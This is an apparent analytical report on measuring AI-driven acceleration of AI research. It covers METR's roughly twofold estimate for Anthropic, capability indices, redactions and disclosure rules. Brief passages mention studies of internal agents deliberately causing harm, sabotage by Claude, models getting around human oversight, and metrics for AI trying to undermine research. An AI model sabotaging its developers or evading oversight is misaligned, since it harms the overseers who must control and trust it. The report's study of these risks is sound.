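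The average also doesn't show how much people differ. Ten researchers would average 3.1 agent-workdays if eight each kept one agent busy all day and the other two each kept eleven or twelve busy. OpenAI's spending figures suggest a distribution like this, since the 90th percentile is more than eleven times the median. A company that wants to know how its research is changing should therefore publish the distribution as well as the total.

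### Headcount and the use of computing

Most of these figures are hard to interpret without headcount. If a company runs 50% more experiments with 50% more researchers, the average number of experiments per researcher hasn't changed. Per-person figures account for headcount but can change when the mix of staff changes. For example, under OpenAI's broad definition of a researcher, hiring more infrastructure engineers who use agents heavily would raise the average even if everyone else worked as before.

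The other main input is computing power, which a company divides between serving customers, training models and running research experiments. Agents also use computing power, so they can leave less for the experiments they are supposed to speed up. The share that goes to research could be a better sign of a company's plans than the total, because the total also grows when the company gains customers.

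OpenAI's September post shows how quickly researchers can move computing from one use to another. On August 7, OpenAI restricted its Astra model to more secure research environments after finding early evidence that the model might have critical hacking abilities. In the following week, reinforcement learning work used 59.2% less computing on Astra-class models, the company's strongest, and 17.2% more on other models. The increase made up for about 85% of the decrease. These percentages imply that Astra-class models had been using about a quarter of this computing, and that the total fell by only about 2%.

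### More activity doesn't have to mean more progress

Among people at OpenAI who run experiments, the average number of experiments per person was higher in August 2026 than at any time since the company began tracking it in January 2025. It rose along with the use of Codex, but OpenAI notes that its available computing had also grown significantly. More computing would have let people run more experiments even without agents. The average also leaves out people who run no experiments, so it would rise if those who run only a few stopped.

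OpenAI's researchers have also been contributing code faster, and Anthropic's count of merged code had risen about eightfold by the second quarter of 2026. Anthropic says it doesn't reward people for the number of lines they write, which removes one reason to inflate the count. But METR (2026) warned in July that it is difficult to infer research productivity from the amount of code.

Data from outside AI companies suggest that the difference can be large. *Where is the acceleration of science?* (2026) discusses a study of software production by Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang, in which AI increased lines of code more than tenfold but had a far smaller effect on the number of releases. Releases are also an imperfect measure, since some are much more important than others, but each is at least something that the developers considered finished.

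One reason for the difference is that new code has to pass through several later stages. OpenAI's researchers have to design an improvement, write tests for it, build the software to try it at scale, catch bugs during training and combine it with everything else in the main training run. Suppose a team can write the code for 30 ideas a month but can test only ten at scale. If agents let it write the code for 90, its code output triples, but it still tests only ten. It may choose a better ten, but the line count doesn't measure that. OpenAI expects the tasks hardest to automate to take up a growing share of researchers' effort and become the main bottlenecks.

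A less common indicator is how often researchers ask each other for help. At OpenAI, posts to one of the main internal technical support channels fell during 2026, and as far as the company knows, people weren't asking in another human-staffed channel instead. Fewer people came to several teams' troubleshooting office hours, and one team stopped holding them. OpenAI's staff say coding agents are very good at this troubleshooting.

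This is useful evidence about messy work, because a fault in research infrastructure often has an unclear cause and no test that an agent can run. It also shows that a particular bottleneck has become smaller, which a count of tokens or lines can't do. However, people would also ask for less help if the infrastructure had become more reliable, and the number of posts doesn't show whether the agents' answers were good.

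### How a capability index works

To find out whether models are improving faster, a company needs to compare models from different years. No single benchmark works for long, because old models score close to zero on hard benchmarks and new ones saturate the easy ones. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*, or ECI, deals with this by combining many benchmarks into one scale. It models a score as

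score = σ(α(*C* − *D*)),

where σ is the same S-shaped function as in METR's time-horizon formula. *C* is the model's ability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and α sets how steeply scores rise with ability. When *C* equals *D*, the predicted score is 50%.

This table uses two invented benchmarks, both with an α of 0.1. The easier one has a difficulty of 140 and the harder one 165.

| Model's ability (*C*) | Easier benchmark | Harder benchmark |
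|---|---|---|
| 150 | 73% | 18% |
| 160 | 88% | 38% |
| 170 | 95% | 62% |
| 180 | 98% | 82% |

Raising a model's ability score from 150 to 160 adds 15 percentage points on one benchmark and 20 on the other, but the formula treats both as a ten-point gain in ability. Going from 170 to 180 adds about three percentage points on the easier benchmark, so a few faulty questions could hide the improvement. The harder benchmark still clearly separates a model at 170 from one at 180.

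Nobody knows the abilities or difficulties in advance, so a computer searches for the values of *C*, *D* and α that best fit all the known scores. The models don't all need to have taken the same tests, as long as some shared tests link them. If a 2024 model and a 2025 model share one benchmark, and the 2025 model shares another with a 2026 model, the calculation can place all three on the same scale.

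The zero and the size of a point are arbitrary. Adding 20 to every ability and every difficulty, for example, would leave all the predicted scores unchanged. A *C* of 160 is therefore meaningless by itself, but the difference between two models is meaningful, and so is the speed at which *C* rises. Fitting a straight line to each leading model's *C* against its date gives a slope in points per year. If the slope goes from 15 points a year to 30, the acceleration is 2.

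This calculation treats every point as the same amount of progress, much as the time-horizon chart treats every doubling. If points are easier to gain higher up the scale, the slope will increase even if research doesn't speed up. Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) considers ECI trends very useful for detecting acceleration, but says an acceleration would be easier to interpret if points were clearly linked to something in the real world, such as revenue.

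### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most detailed outside study of acceleration at an AI company is METR's study of Anthropic, which ran from August 12 to October 29, 2026. According to Bot Mutiny, METR put in the equivalent of about two and a half people working full time for eleven weeks. They held about 15 interviews with Anthropic's staff and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR's own description, which Mowshowitz quotes, also lists Anthropic's analyses of speedup from AI, forecasts for a future model, and data on the separate stages of training. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

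METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free tokens, which METR used mostly to analyse data. One team member had discussed a job at Anthropic and turned down an offer, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work.

The main public measurement uses the AECI, Anthropic's version of the capability index. METR compared growth since October 2025 with growth between March 2024 and October 2025.

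| Estimate | Acceleration |
|---|---|
| Main AECI estimate | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Range under other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| With models from all developers included | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgment | about 2, with 1.3 or 3 not surprising |

An acceleration of 1.9 means that Anthropic's models improved almost as much in one year as they would have in two at the earlier pace. The 95% interval reflects the small number of models and the scatter of their scores around the line, but not the uncertainty about which method METR should have used. Different methods give accelerations ranging from 1.1, which is hardly any, to 2.9, which means the models were improving nearly three times as fast as before.

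The estimate that uses all developers' models may be lower partly because Anthropic was catching up. Suppose that in October 2025 Anthropic's best model scored 140 and the best model from any company scored 145, and that a year later an Anthropic model led with 169. Anthropic's best score would have risen by 29 points and the best score from any company by 24. If those scores had previously risen by 15.3 and 17 points a year, respectively, the pace would have increased by factors of 1.9 and 1.4.

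METR gives two possible explanations for the difference. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, in which case the 1.9 is probably too high. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, in which case other companies' scores exaggerate their models' abilities and the Anthropic-only figure is the better guide to Anthropic's progress. The public data aren't enough to tell which explanation is right, and both could be partly true.

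METR's overall judgment of about twice the earlier rate also rests on evidence the public can't see, because Anthropic redacted more than half of what METR found most informative. According to Brinsa, most but not all of the METR staff who worked on the assessment thought a doubling was likely. Someone with only the published numbers might reasonably settle on a lower figure, perhaps between 1.4 and 1.9 times the earlier rate.

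### How much of the acceleration comes from AI?

METR guesses that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%, and calls this judgment substantially uncertain. The 80% applies only to the added speed, not to all of Anthropic's progress. If models are improving 1.9 times as fast as before, the added speed is 0.9, and AI's part gives an acceleration of

1 + 0.8 × 0.9 ≈ 1.7.

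The remaining 20% of the acceleration would have made progress about 1.2 times as fast without AI's help. This split assumes that the causes' effects add together. If they multiply instead, AI's part is 1.9 to the power 0.8, which is also about 1.7.

The calculation is also a bit rough because the 1.9 is an average over the year since October 2025, while the 80% applies to the end of that year. METR thinks causes other than AI probably influenced the acceleration in late 2025, so AI's share over the whole year may well be lower.

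The timing supports this. A model takes months to develop, so a tool that staff get in November can do little to help with a model they finish in December. Agents were also much weaker in autumn 2025 than a year later, and OpenAI's median researcher was still spending almost nothing on them in February 2026. If Anthropic's staff used agents about as little, something else must have helped start the acceleration, even if agents later kept it going.

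As Cotra explains, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets a threshold for dramatic acceleration that depends on the cause of progress as well as its speed. Anthropic reaches the threshold when models improve at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and when AI, rather than growth in computing or other inputs, is a plausible cause.

### Was it the computing?

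According to METR, higher spending on training doesn't explain why Anthropic's models improved faster. Training compute had been growing for years, and the earlier trend already included that growth, so compute would have had to grow faster to make the trend steeper. Lorica notes that METR confidently ruled this out, whereas its figure for AI's share is tentative.

Computing for experiments is a different matter. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that if AI makes researchers more productive, a company has a strong reason to give them more computing, because they now have more ideas to test. The argument uses the model by Ryan Greenblatt mentioned earlier, in which

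software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research computing^0.45.

If AI doubles the amount of research labour and computing stays the same, progress becomes 2^0.55, or about 1.46, times as fast. If the company also doubles its computing for experiments, progress speeds up by a further factor of 2^0.45, or about 1.37, making it twice as fast overall. Labour then accounts for 55% of the acceleration and computing for 45%. Tadepalli applies this split to METR's 80% and attributes 44% to AI and 36% to computing, with the other 20% still unexplained.

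The next table shows how much progress AI alone would add under each view.

| Total acceleration | If AI's share is 80% | If AI's share is 44% |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| 1.9 | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| 2.8 | 2.4 | 1.8 |

Some of what Anthropic's staff told METR fits Tadepalli's account. One researcher said that writing code no longer held the work back, and that only ideas and computing did. But Tadepalli offers no measurement of the extra computing, and infers it from what would have been sensible for Anthropic to do. Tadepalli also assumes that each additional unit of computing costs the same, but Anthropic has to buy scarce chips or take them away from customers and training. By Tadepalli's calculation, AI's share returns to 80% if the cost of another unit rises about two and a half times whenever the amount of computing doubles.

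The disagreement is partly about what it means for AI to cause something. If Anthropic bought the extra computing only because agents had made more experiments worth running, then without the agents it would have had neither the extra computing nor the extra experiments, and it seems fair to credit AI with both. But Tadepalli's division is more useful than METR's to a government considering limits on research computing, which needs to know how much progress would slow if the company kept its agents but lost the extra chips.

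### A faster pace or a single jump?

In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's chart of the AECI data with Claude's help. The points can be described by a straight line, but dprkay found that they also fit a jump at Mythos Preview followed by a line 1.63 times as steep as the one before it.

METR's trend rises by about 29 points a year, which implies an earlier pace of about 15. A pace 1.63 times as fast as the earlier one would add roughly 25 points a year, and a single jump of about four points would make up the difference over the first year. Both descriptions therefore imply about the same progress so far. In the following year, METR's straight line would add 29 points, while the slower pace would add only 25 unless there were another jump.

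There may have been a jump because Mythos Preview belonged to a new and larger class of model. In Anthropic's own analysis, it was about 5.8 points above the earlier trend, while Claude Opus 4.7, a later model of the older class, was only about one point above that trend, which seems to support a jump. But there are so few models that the result depends heavily on which are included, and dprkay's version leaves out Anthropic's smaller Sonnet models. Even if there was a jump, the pace after Mythos was well above the earlier pace.

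### What happened at OpenAI

Coding agents aren't unique to Anthropic, so if they caused most of the acceleration there, a similar change should eventually appear at OpenAI. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a comment thread that began in 2024 and continued after METR's assessment, compares the two companies using the public ECI (nostalgebraist, 2024).

The slope for the best models roughly doubled in mid-to-late 2024, around the time that companies introduced reasoning models, which learn through reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering. Almost all of that acceleration came from OpenAI, and it was the company's only one. Anthropic's slope didn't change until late 2025, about a year later, when it also roughly doubled.

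Nobody attributed OpenAI's acceleration in 2024 to coding agents, which were too weak at the time. nostalgebraist therefore suggests that Anthropic's acceleration may have the same cause as OpenAI's, large-scale training of reasoning models, which Anthropic may have got working later. This would explain why the estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes other developers. METR also acknowledges that Anthropic's earlier pace may have been unusually slow, which would make a return to normal look like acceleration.

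This is probably the most serious challenge to METR's attribution, because it explains the public data about equally well without any contribution from agents. But METR saw internal data on reinforcement learning and on the computing used for each kind of training. If a late start with reasoning models were the main explanation, those data would probably have shown it. METR still concluded that AI accounted for most of the current acceleration, though Anthropic redacted METR's reasons.

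The OpenAI ECI, the version of the index that OpenAI tracks in its November post, could help decide between the two explanations. If agents are the main cause, OpenAI's line should bend upward a second time, because its researchers went from using agents very little in February to running them, by the summer, for more hours than they worked themselves. If the cause was reasoning training, the line should stay straight, because OpenAI has already had that acceleration.

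In the public ECI data, nostalgebraist found no second bend at OpenAI. This is only weak evidence so far against agents as the cause, because most of the growth in agent use came after June and the models that benefit from it would appear months later. On July 20, OpenAI also shut down the service it used for training, which it later restored with tighter restrictions. It paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks as well. Both interruptions would have slowed its models' improvement just as its researchers were using agents more. A second bend in 2027 would be much better evidence for METR's explanation than anything from OpenAI so far.

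### The index mostly covers well-specified tasks

All these estimates depend on benchmarks with clear answers. METR limits its conclusion to well-specified tasks and says the link between its figures and broader real-world ability is uncertain. A model could improve twice as fast at well-specified tasks, such as fixing an export button, without improving any faster at choosing which experiment to run.

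The formula makes the index less sensitive to some kinds of ability. If scores on a benchmark hardly rise as models get better at everything else, the benchmark has a low α. It then provides little information about *C* and has little influence on the index. That influence is roughly proportional to α squared, so a benchmark with half the α counts for about a quarter as much. In TASTE, the test of choosing between research proposals described earlier, newer models did about as well as a coin toss. Adding a test like that to the index would hardly change its slope, even though someone interested in research judgment would want to know about the lack of improvement.

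Whether a rising index means better performance on messy work depends on why benchmark scores rise together. Epoch AI suggests two possible reasons. Companies may work on each field separately, for example by buying training data for mathematics, programming and law, and ensure that every new model improves in all of them. A rising index would then indicate little about work that companies don't train for. Or a general ability, somewhat like IQ in people, may underlie all the scores, in which case models should also get better at messy work.

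Naam used the ECI to estimate that, on September 1, the best models could complete 26.7-hour tasks with 80% reliability. This was 133 times the figure for real work inside OpenAI, which implies that OpenAI's agents managed only tasks of about 12 minutes at that reliability. Part of the gap exists because the estimate covers the best models from any company, while the OpenAI figure covers the models its staff were using. Employees' familiarity with their own systems may also account for part of it.

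Those differences matter less for judging acceleration, which depends on the rate of improvement. Naam finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon on internal work grew much more slowly between June and October than index-based forecasts implied. Yet OpenAI's success rates for March and October, converted to a 50% horizon, suggest growth about as fast as METR's chart shows. Agents may have become much better at tasks they used to fail without becoming reliable enough to succeed 80% of the time, or staff may have changed what they delegate.

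A company could measure the link directly by giving each new model the same expert-graded research tasks and plotting the grades against the index. If grades rise steadily with the index, a doubling of the index's slope would mean that the ability to do messy research is also improving faster. If grades rise and then level off, the index would keep showing acceleration after research judgment had stopped improving.

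## What companies disclose and what they withhold

Most evidence about long and messy work comes from a company's own logs, accounts and staff. Companies have published a lot of it since the summer of 2026, but they choose what to publish, when, and in what form. For example, if a company gave each new model the same expert-graded research tasks, the company would decide whether to share the grades with outsiders.

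### What companies could report

Chan and colleagues, who work with the research organisation GovAI, propose 14 metrics for tracking AI R&D automation. They rate how feasible each would be for a company to collect and how sensitive it would be to share. These nine have the most to do with long or messy work:

| Metric | What the company would record | Feasibility | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
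| Research evaluations | Scores on tasks such as reproducing papers or picking ideas to test | High | Low |
| Comparison trials | Results of people alone, AI alone and both together on research tasks | Moderate | Low to moderate |
| Staff surveys | How staff use AI and how much it speeds up each kind of task | High | Low |
| High-stakes decisions | How AI was involved in decisions such as launching a training run | Low to moderate | High |
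| Researchers' time | Shares of time spent on coding, designing experiments, checking AI's work and so on | Moderate | Low to moderate |
| Defects | How much AI-generated work has faults, how serious they are and when someone found them | Low to moderate | Moderate to high |
| Use of computing | Amounts that go to training, experiments, internal agents and customers | Moderate to high | High |
| Capital share | Computing as a percentage of all R&D spending | High | Moderate |
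| Permission lists | What agents may do with and without a person's approval | Moderate to high | Moderate to high |

The other five are researcher headcount and performance, the computing power needed to reach a given score, and three metrics about AI systems that misbehave and whether the company would catch them.

Companies already publish evaluations and staff surveys, probably because these are the easiest to collect and the least sensitive. But most evaluations cover software tasks with answer keys, and staff may overestimate how much AI helps them.

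The metric on high-stakes decisions would be more informative about judgment. For each decision, staff would record whether AI had proposed the options, supplied analysis, drafted the memo, or made a recommendation that people adopted with little change. Chan and colleagues suggest adding these questions to approvals that a company already requires, such as the sign-off for a training run. If people adopted AI's recommendation almost unchanged in 40% of decisions, up from 5% a year earlier, they would clearly be trusting AI with work that Anthropic says AI still does much worse than skilled staff. The survey wouldn't show whether the decisions were good, and researchers might understate AI's part in them to protect their reputations.

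Publishing how researchers spend their time seems to be the best compromise. Software would classify what is on their screens, and the company would publish the average share of time for each activity. If researchers spend less time on coding but as long as before on choosing experiments and analysing results, the agent is helping only with code. If they spend less time on all three and the results are as good as before, AI is probably helping with the messier work too. The software would miss thinking done away from a screen, and employees may object to the tracking.

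The list doesn't include success rates on delegated tasks, which OpenAI began publishing in September. The closest metric on the list is the defects metric, but it works much better for code than for research. Someone will probably notice a bug in an export button within days, while a flaw in an analysis might take years to find, and experts may disagree about whether it is a flaw.

Chan and colleagues also warn that the metrics could miss an important change. If AI did almost everything in a research project except set the direction, progress would be limited by how fast people could set it. If AI then learned to do that too, progress could speed up dramatically, but measures of how much work AI does would barely move, because AI was already doing almost all of it.

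### What companies publish now

OpenAI's posts from September and November are probably the fullest public account of delegated work at an AI company. They cover success rates by task length and type, spending on agents, and the number of experiments people run. Anthropic publishes long risk reports and the share of its research that Claude leads. Its system cards include staff surveys and capability-index results.

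The second of these risk reports came out on August 14, 2026 and covers the period to July 15. It disclosed Model 2, an internal model that Anthropic has no plans to release, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, was grateful for 186 pages of mostly new material, some of it alarming, that Anthropic "did not have to disclose". Mowshowitz was assuming that Anthropic wasn't silently leaving out the worst.

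The risk report is less informative about how well Claude does research. According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company's best task-based tests had saturated, and it still rated the risk from automated R&D "low", but with noticeably less conviction than before. Once such tests saturate, a rating must rely more on staff estimates and trends in the capability index, which are harder for readers to check.

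Google has published less detail of this kind. Its parent company, Alphabet, said on an earnings call that AI generated 50% of Google's new code, but that figure doesn't show how hard the work was or how much of the code people had to fix. Google, Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI all took part in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot study of the AI agents that companies use internally. The study examined whether agents might deliberately cause harm inside a company, so it doesn't measure how well they do ordinary research.

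Readers can't use the published figures to rank the companies. Google's 50% is a share of code, OpenAI's success rates cover only delegated tasks, and Anthropic's 26% covers all its research. A company with the best agents on every measure could still publish the lowest figure. A company can also change its method from one publication to the next, as OpenAI did between September and November, or stop publishing a measure when the results look bad.

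### What the law requires

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) is the clearest example of a law that covers companies' internal use of their models. Chan and colleagues report that large developers must describe how they assess and manage catastrophic risks from this use, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. Developers must also send summaries of these assessments to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months.

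A company can meet the duty to describe its approach without giving any figures. It might write that it tests each model for dangerous abilities before most staff can use it, without mentioning, for example, that its agents finish 35% of tasks that take a person four to eight hours. The summaries may contain more, but they go to officials, and the law doesn't prescribe any measure of performance.

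New York's RAISE Act similarly requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary. Companies that sign it agree to assess serious risks and report on them to the EU's AI Office, including results from model evaluations. But the EU's rules mainly apply to models that companies put on the market. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* argues that ambiguities like this could let purely internal systems escape the rules, and that assessments made at a single point in time don't suit systems that a company keeps changing.

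None of these three sets of rules requires a company to publish a success rate, a time horizon or an uplift for its internal work. The EU's AI Act does require some disclosure of the computing used for training, and Chan and colleagues note that many companies had stopped publishing this information in 2024. So a company generally wouldn't have to disclose that its agents had gone from finishing a third of its day-long research tasks to two thirds.

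### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

In its August risk report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, METR found that the private version of the report gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR also calculated the acceleration from one of the leading indicators in the private report and got 1.97.

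The public statement was consistent with the private estimate, but it left out most of the useful information. If a company's best estimate is 1.97, with a standard deviation of 0.3, the chance that the true figure is above 2 is about 46%. Someone who reads "not yet by a factor of 2" might reasonably imagine 1.3 and can't know that the odds are nearly even. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

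Later statements were hard to compare with this one. According to Mowshowitz, the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 put the speedup at 1.5 or more in September. In early November, Anthropic wrote in its S-1, the document a company files before selling shares to the US public, that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatic acceleration. METR then published its estimate of about two. Both a constant speedup of 1.97 and a rise from 1.6 to 2.1 would fit all four statements, so readers couldn't tell from Anthropic's wording whether research had sped up between August and November.

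### When is the threshold crossed?

A factor of two matters because Anthropic uses it as a threshold in its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's own rules for managing dangerous abilities. An earlier version set the threshold at making two years of progress, at the 2018–2024 pace, in one year. Since July 2026, the threshold has been met if progress reaches, or is expected to reach, twice the fastest sustained pace from before AI contributed much to research, and AI is a plausible cause.

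The result can depend on which earlier pace is used for comparison. METR's estimate was 1.9 for Anthropic's own models but only 1.4 with all developers' models included. If Anthropic's models were improving slowly before October 2025, twice their pace is easier to reach than twice the whole field's pace. A company could also interpret "a plausible cause" in different ways. If AI had to account for the whole doubling by itself, the roughly 1.7 that METR's estimates imply for AI's contribution would be too low.

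Cotra, who works at METR but didn't work on the assessment or see the unredacted version, concluded from the policy and METR's findings that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. METR was more cautious about the models Anthropic had as of July 15. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from those models was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed an early-warning threshold.

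These two findings are compatible because an early warning is supposed to come while the risk is still low. But if METR is right, the warning may have been due in July, and the public first heard of it on November 5.

Other companies define their thresholds differently. OpenAI's "High" threshold for AI self-improvement is met when a model has the same impact as giving every researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with how researchers worked in 2024. Google DeepMind's framework refers to models that could significantly accelerate AI development. Neither definition is tied to a particular measurement, so an outsider would find it hard to tell whether either company had reached its threshold, even with all the figures in the table above.

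### What Anthropic redacted

METR alone controlled the methods and conclusions of its assessment. Anthropic could decline requests for data and redact anything that wasn't already public. METR could say where Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. METR could share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they covered.

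The redactions cover the most disputed questions. Cotra points out that METR's reasons for thinking AI is behind most of the current acceleration are missing, and Mowshowitz says the same of its analysis of bottlenecks that might slow progress. Outsiders can use public benchmarks to check roughly how fast the models are improving, but they have little evidence for judging why they are improving or whether the improvement will continue. METR acknowledged that readers have to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

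Readers have to trust METR's judgment as well as its accuracy in copying down numbers. METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to put it together. Other experts might have reached a different conclusion from the same evidence.

Anthropic had redacted much less important material in earlier reviews. METR (2025) found that the redactions in a report on the risk of sabotage by Claude were accurately marked and, on balance, justified. For their October 2026 *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes worked under worse terms than METR's acceleration team. They saw only the internal risk report, and Anthropic could have vetoed the whole review. But Anthropic redacted nothing, and the reviewers didn't change any of their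 conclusions.

So the formal terms seem to have mattered less than the subject. A reviewer can discuss whether a model might sabotage its developers without revealing much about how to train a better one. But the best evidence for why a company's research is speeding up is often a description of what the company is doing well. Anthropic had the same problem in the spring, when it said that the gains it could identify in Mythos Preview came from people's research and not from AI help. It conceded that this was the claim it could least support publicly, because the details were sensitive.

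### The case for publishing more

Outsiders can make useful estimates from a single published figure. Kwa used the eightfold rise in merged code to estimate that coding agents had at least doubled what Anthropic's researchers could do, and others could then challenge the assumptions. Tadepalli's argument that extra computing explains much of the acceleration depends on how fast Anthropic increased its computing for experiments. Anthropic could help settle the matter by publishing that growth rate, without revealing what any of the experiments were.

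Experts were also surprised by what they learned in November, which suggests the public record had been a poor guide. According to Mowshowitz, METR's team hadn't expected substantial acceleration, and Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. Davidson (2026) wrote in *Updates from METR report* that AI was already much better at AI research, and improving faster, than he had realised. If people who study the question full-time were this far off, governments relying on public information probably were too.

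The delay matters because the models keep improving. At METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months, a time horizon grows by about 80% in three months. If a government needs six months to write and pass a rule, the rule would apply to agents with three times the horizon of the ones the government had read about, even if it started on the day of publication.

Liam Byrne, who chairs the UK House of Commons committee responsible for business and science, asked Anthropic for the full METR assessment, and the company declined. His letter of December 4, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (Byrne, 2026), asked again for a confidential copy by December 11. Byrne argues that a commercial reason for not publishing material doesn't justify withholding it from a committee that has to judge the risks. In the United States, Mowshowitz endorsed a proposal that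 Congress subpoena Anthropic.

### The case for withholding

Anthropic's main reason for the redactions is that the details could help other AI developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, made this argument and added that the material was commercially sensitive, but he acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. If the danger is that AI development is moving too fast, publishing details that speed up four other companies could do more harm than good.

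This is a strong argument for withholding methods but a much weaker one for withholding results. If a company published records showing that moving a fifth of its computing from one stage of training to another doubled the gains from each experiment, a rival could copy the change within weeks. A rival wouldn't learn how to build better agents from knowing that Anthropic's finish 40% of day-long research tasks. It might decide to invest more in agents, but it could already have decided that from METR's headline finding, which Anthropic allowed METR to publish.

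The same secrecy also protects Anthropic's lead, and outsiders can't easily tell how much each motive matters. Byrne wrote that Anthropic's reasoning adds to concerns that companies put competition ahead of public safety. That seems a bit harsh, since the risk of speeding up rivals is real whatever the motive. But Anthropic shouldn't be the only judge of what is too sensitive to share, because it also benefits from the secrecy.

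Publishing a measure can also make it less accurate. If investors and journalists watched OpenAI's success rate closely, managers could raise it by encouraging staff to delegate easier tasks. A measure with legal consequences would instead give companies a reason to report lower figures. Chan and colleagues warn that companies might understate how much they have automated because they fear government intervention, and a company that faced new duties at a speedup of 2 would have an incentive to settle on an estimate just under the threshold, such as 1.97.

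A company could also avoid bad news by not measuring. According to *METR proposes greater transparency in frontier AI model development and risks*, a machine-written summary from PulseAugur, METR raised this problem when it proposed that developers share more about their internal models. Requiring companies to publish whatever they find would give them more reason not to measure. Requiring every company to make the same measurements would avoid this problem, but people would have to agree on the measurements and update them as models improved.

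Some figures could also harm a company commercially without helping anyone develop AI faster. For example, a high rate of defects in AI-written code would embarrass a company that sells a coding agent. Chan and colleagues expect companies to share strong results for marketing and leave out weak ones, so the figures companies volunteer probably make their agents look better than they are.

### Confidential reports, industry totals and delays

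Companies could give sensitive figures to a government without publishing them. METR recommended in March 2025 that the US government measure how far leading AI developers had automated their research. Chan and colleagues favour confidential reporting for computing use, the capital share, AI's part in high-stakes decisions, and incidents in which AI systems tried to undermine research. Unless it leaked, the information would reach people who can act on it but not rivals. But officials would need enough expertise to interpret it, and voters still couldn't judge whether the government had reacted sensibly.

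Governments could then publish totals or averages for the whole industry. An average works well when there are many similar companies, but only a handful build the most advanced models. If three of them have an acceleration of 1.2 and the fourth has reached 2, the average is 1.4, which looks fairly reassuring and hides the company that matters most. Publishing the highest figure without naming the company would solve this, although people in the industry could probably guess which company it was.

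With so few companies, averages and totals can also reveal individual companies' figures. If two companies report how much computing they use for experiments and the government publishes the total, each can subtract its own figure to learn the other's. With four companies, each learns only the combined figure for the other three, but public estimates of those companies' chips and spending might be enough to work out each one's share.

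Another option is to publish the details after a delay, when rivals have probably found the same methods themselves. This would be very useful for checking whether METR's judgment was sound, but less useful as a warning. After a six-month delay, the leading agents' horizon would be about three times as long as the published one. A delay therefore makes more sense for explanations, such as why research sped up, than for headline figures, such as how much it sped up.

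### Auditors with access like that of staff

Outside auditors can examine sensitive evidence and publish only their conclusions. METR's work with Anthropic is the most ambitious example so far, but other companies have also given outsiders access. For the Frontier Risk Report, METR tested internal models from all four companies, could read the models' reasoning, and wrote a private report for each company. The companies decided which non-public evidence METR could publish, but had no editorial control over the public report. METR stated that, except where it noted otherwise, no redacted information was important to its conclusions.

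Reviews have also led companies to correct themselves. The "automated R&D" section of Anthropic's February risk report relied substantially on non-public evidence, which someone reading only the public report couldn't have checked. METR had access to a draft of an internal review and got answers to more than two dozen questions. METR criticised the section, then published an updated review of a planned revision and expected Anthropic to change the public version accordingly.

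Auditors also create a security risk. According to METR's *Updates* page, attackers stole a key that gave access to public models in 2026, and later that year probed METR's publicly accessible systems. METR believes the attackers got no sensitive information. But an organisation that holds the training secrets of several AI companies is a more attractive target than one that runs public benchmarks, so it would need security close to that of the companies.

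Auditors also depend on the companies' goodwill. Anthropic shared more than METR expected, but it could have refused any request, and it can decide not to invite METR back. An auditor that hopes to return has some reason to be gentle, even if it takes no payment. A law that gave auditors a right to certain records would reduce this problem and also cover companies that don't volunteer.

The most useful addition would probably be a second independent review of the evidence. The public now relies on one team's interpretation of ambiguous evidence, and that team wasn't unanimous. A government institute or another independent group could read the same unredacted material and form its own view before seeing METR's. Both groups could then publish their estimates without revealing any of the evidence. Close estimates, such as 1.9 and 2.1, would make METR's conclusion much more credible. Estimates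 further apart, such as 1.3 and 2.1, would show that the withheld evidence is less decisive than it seemed to its first reviewers.

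## What the numbers would show about capability trends

A second review would make METR's estimate more credible, but it would still describe one company in October 2026. If companies published the same figures every quarter, outsiders could see whether agents are catching up on messy work, how far unreleased models are ahead of public ones, and whether AI is speeding up its own development.

### Does messy work trail clean work by a fixed time?

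Suppose a company's best agent has a 50% time horizon of 40 hours on clean tasks, which come with full instructions and an automatic check, and 4 hours on messy ones. The clean horizon doubles every 3.6 months, as in METR's November estimate. Going from 4 hours to 40 takes about 3.3 doublings (log₂ 10), so the messy horizon would reach 40 hours in about 12 months if it also doubled every 3.6 months, or about 24 months if it doubled every 7.2.

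| Months from now | Clean horizon | Messy horizon, doubling every 3.6 months | Messy horizon, doubling every 7.2 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 hours | 4 hours | 4 hours |
| 12 | 400 hours | 40 hours | 13 hours |
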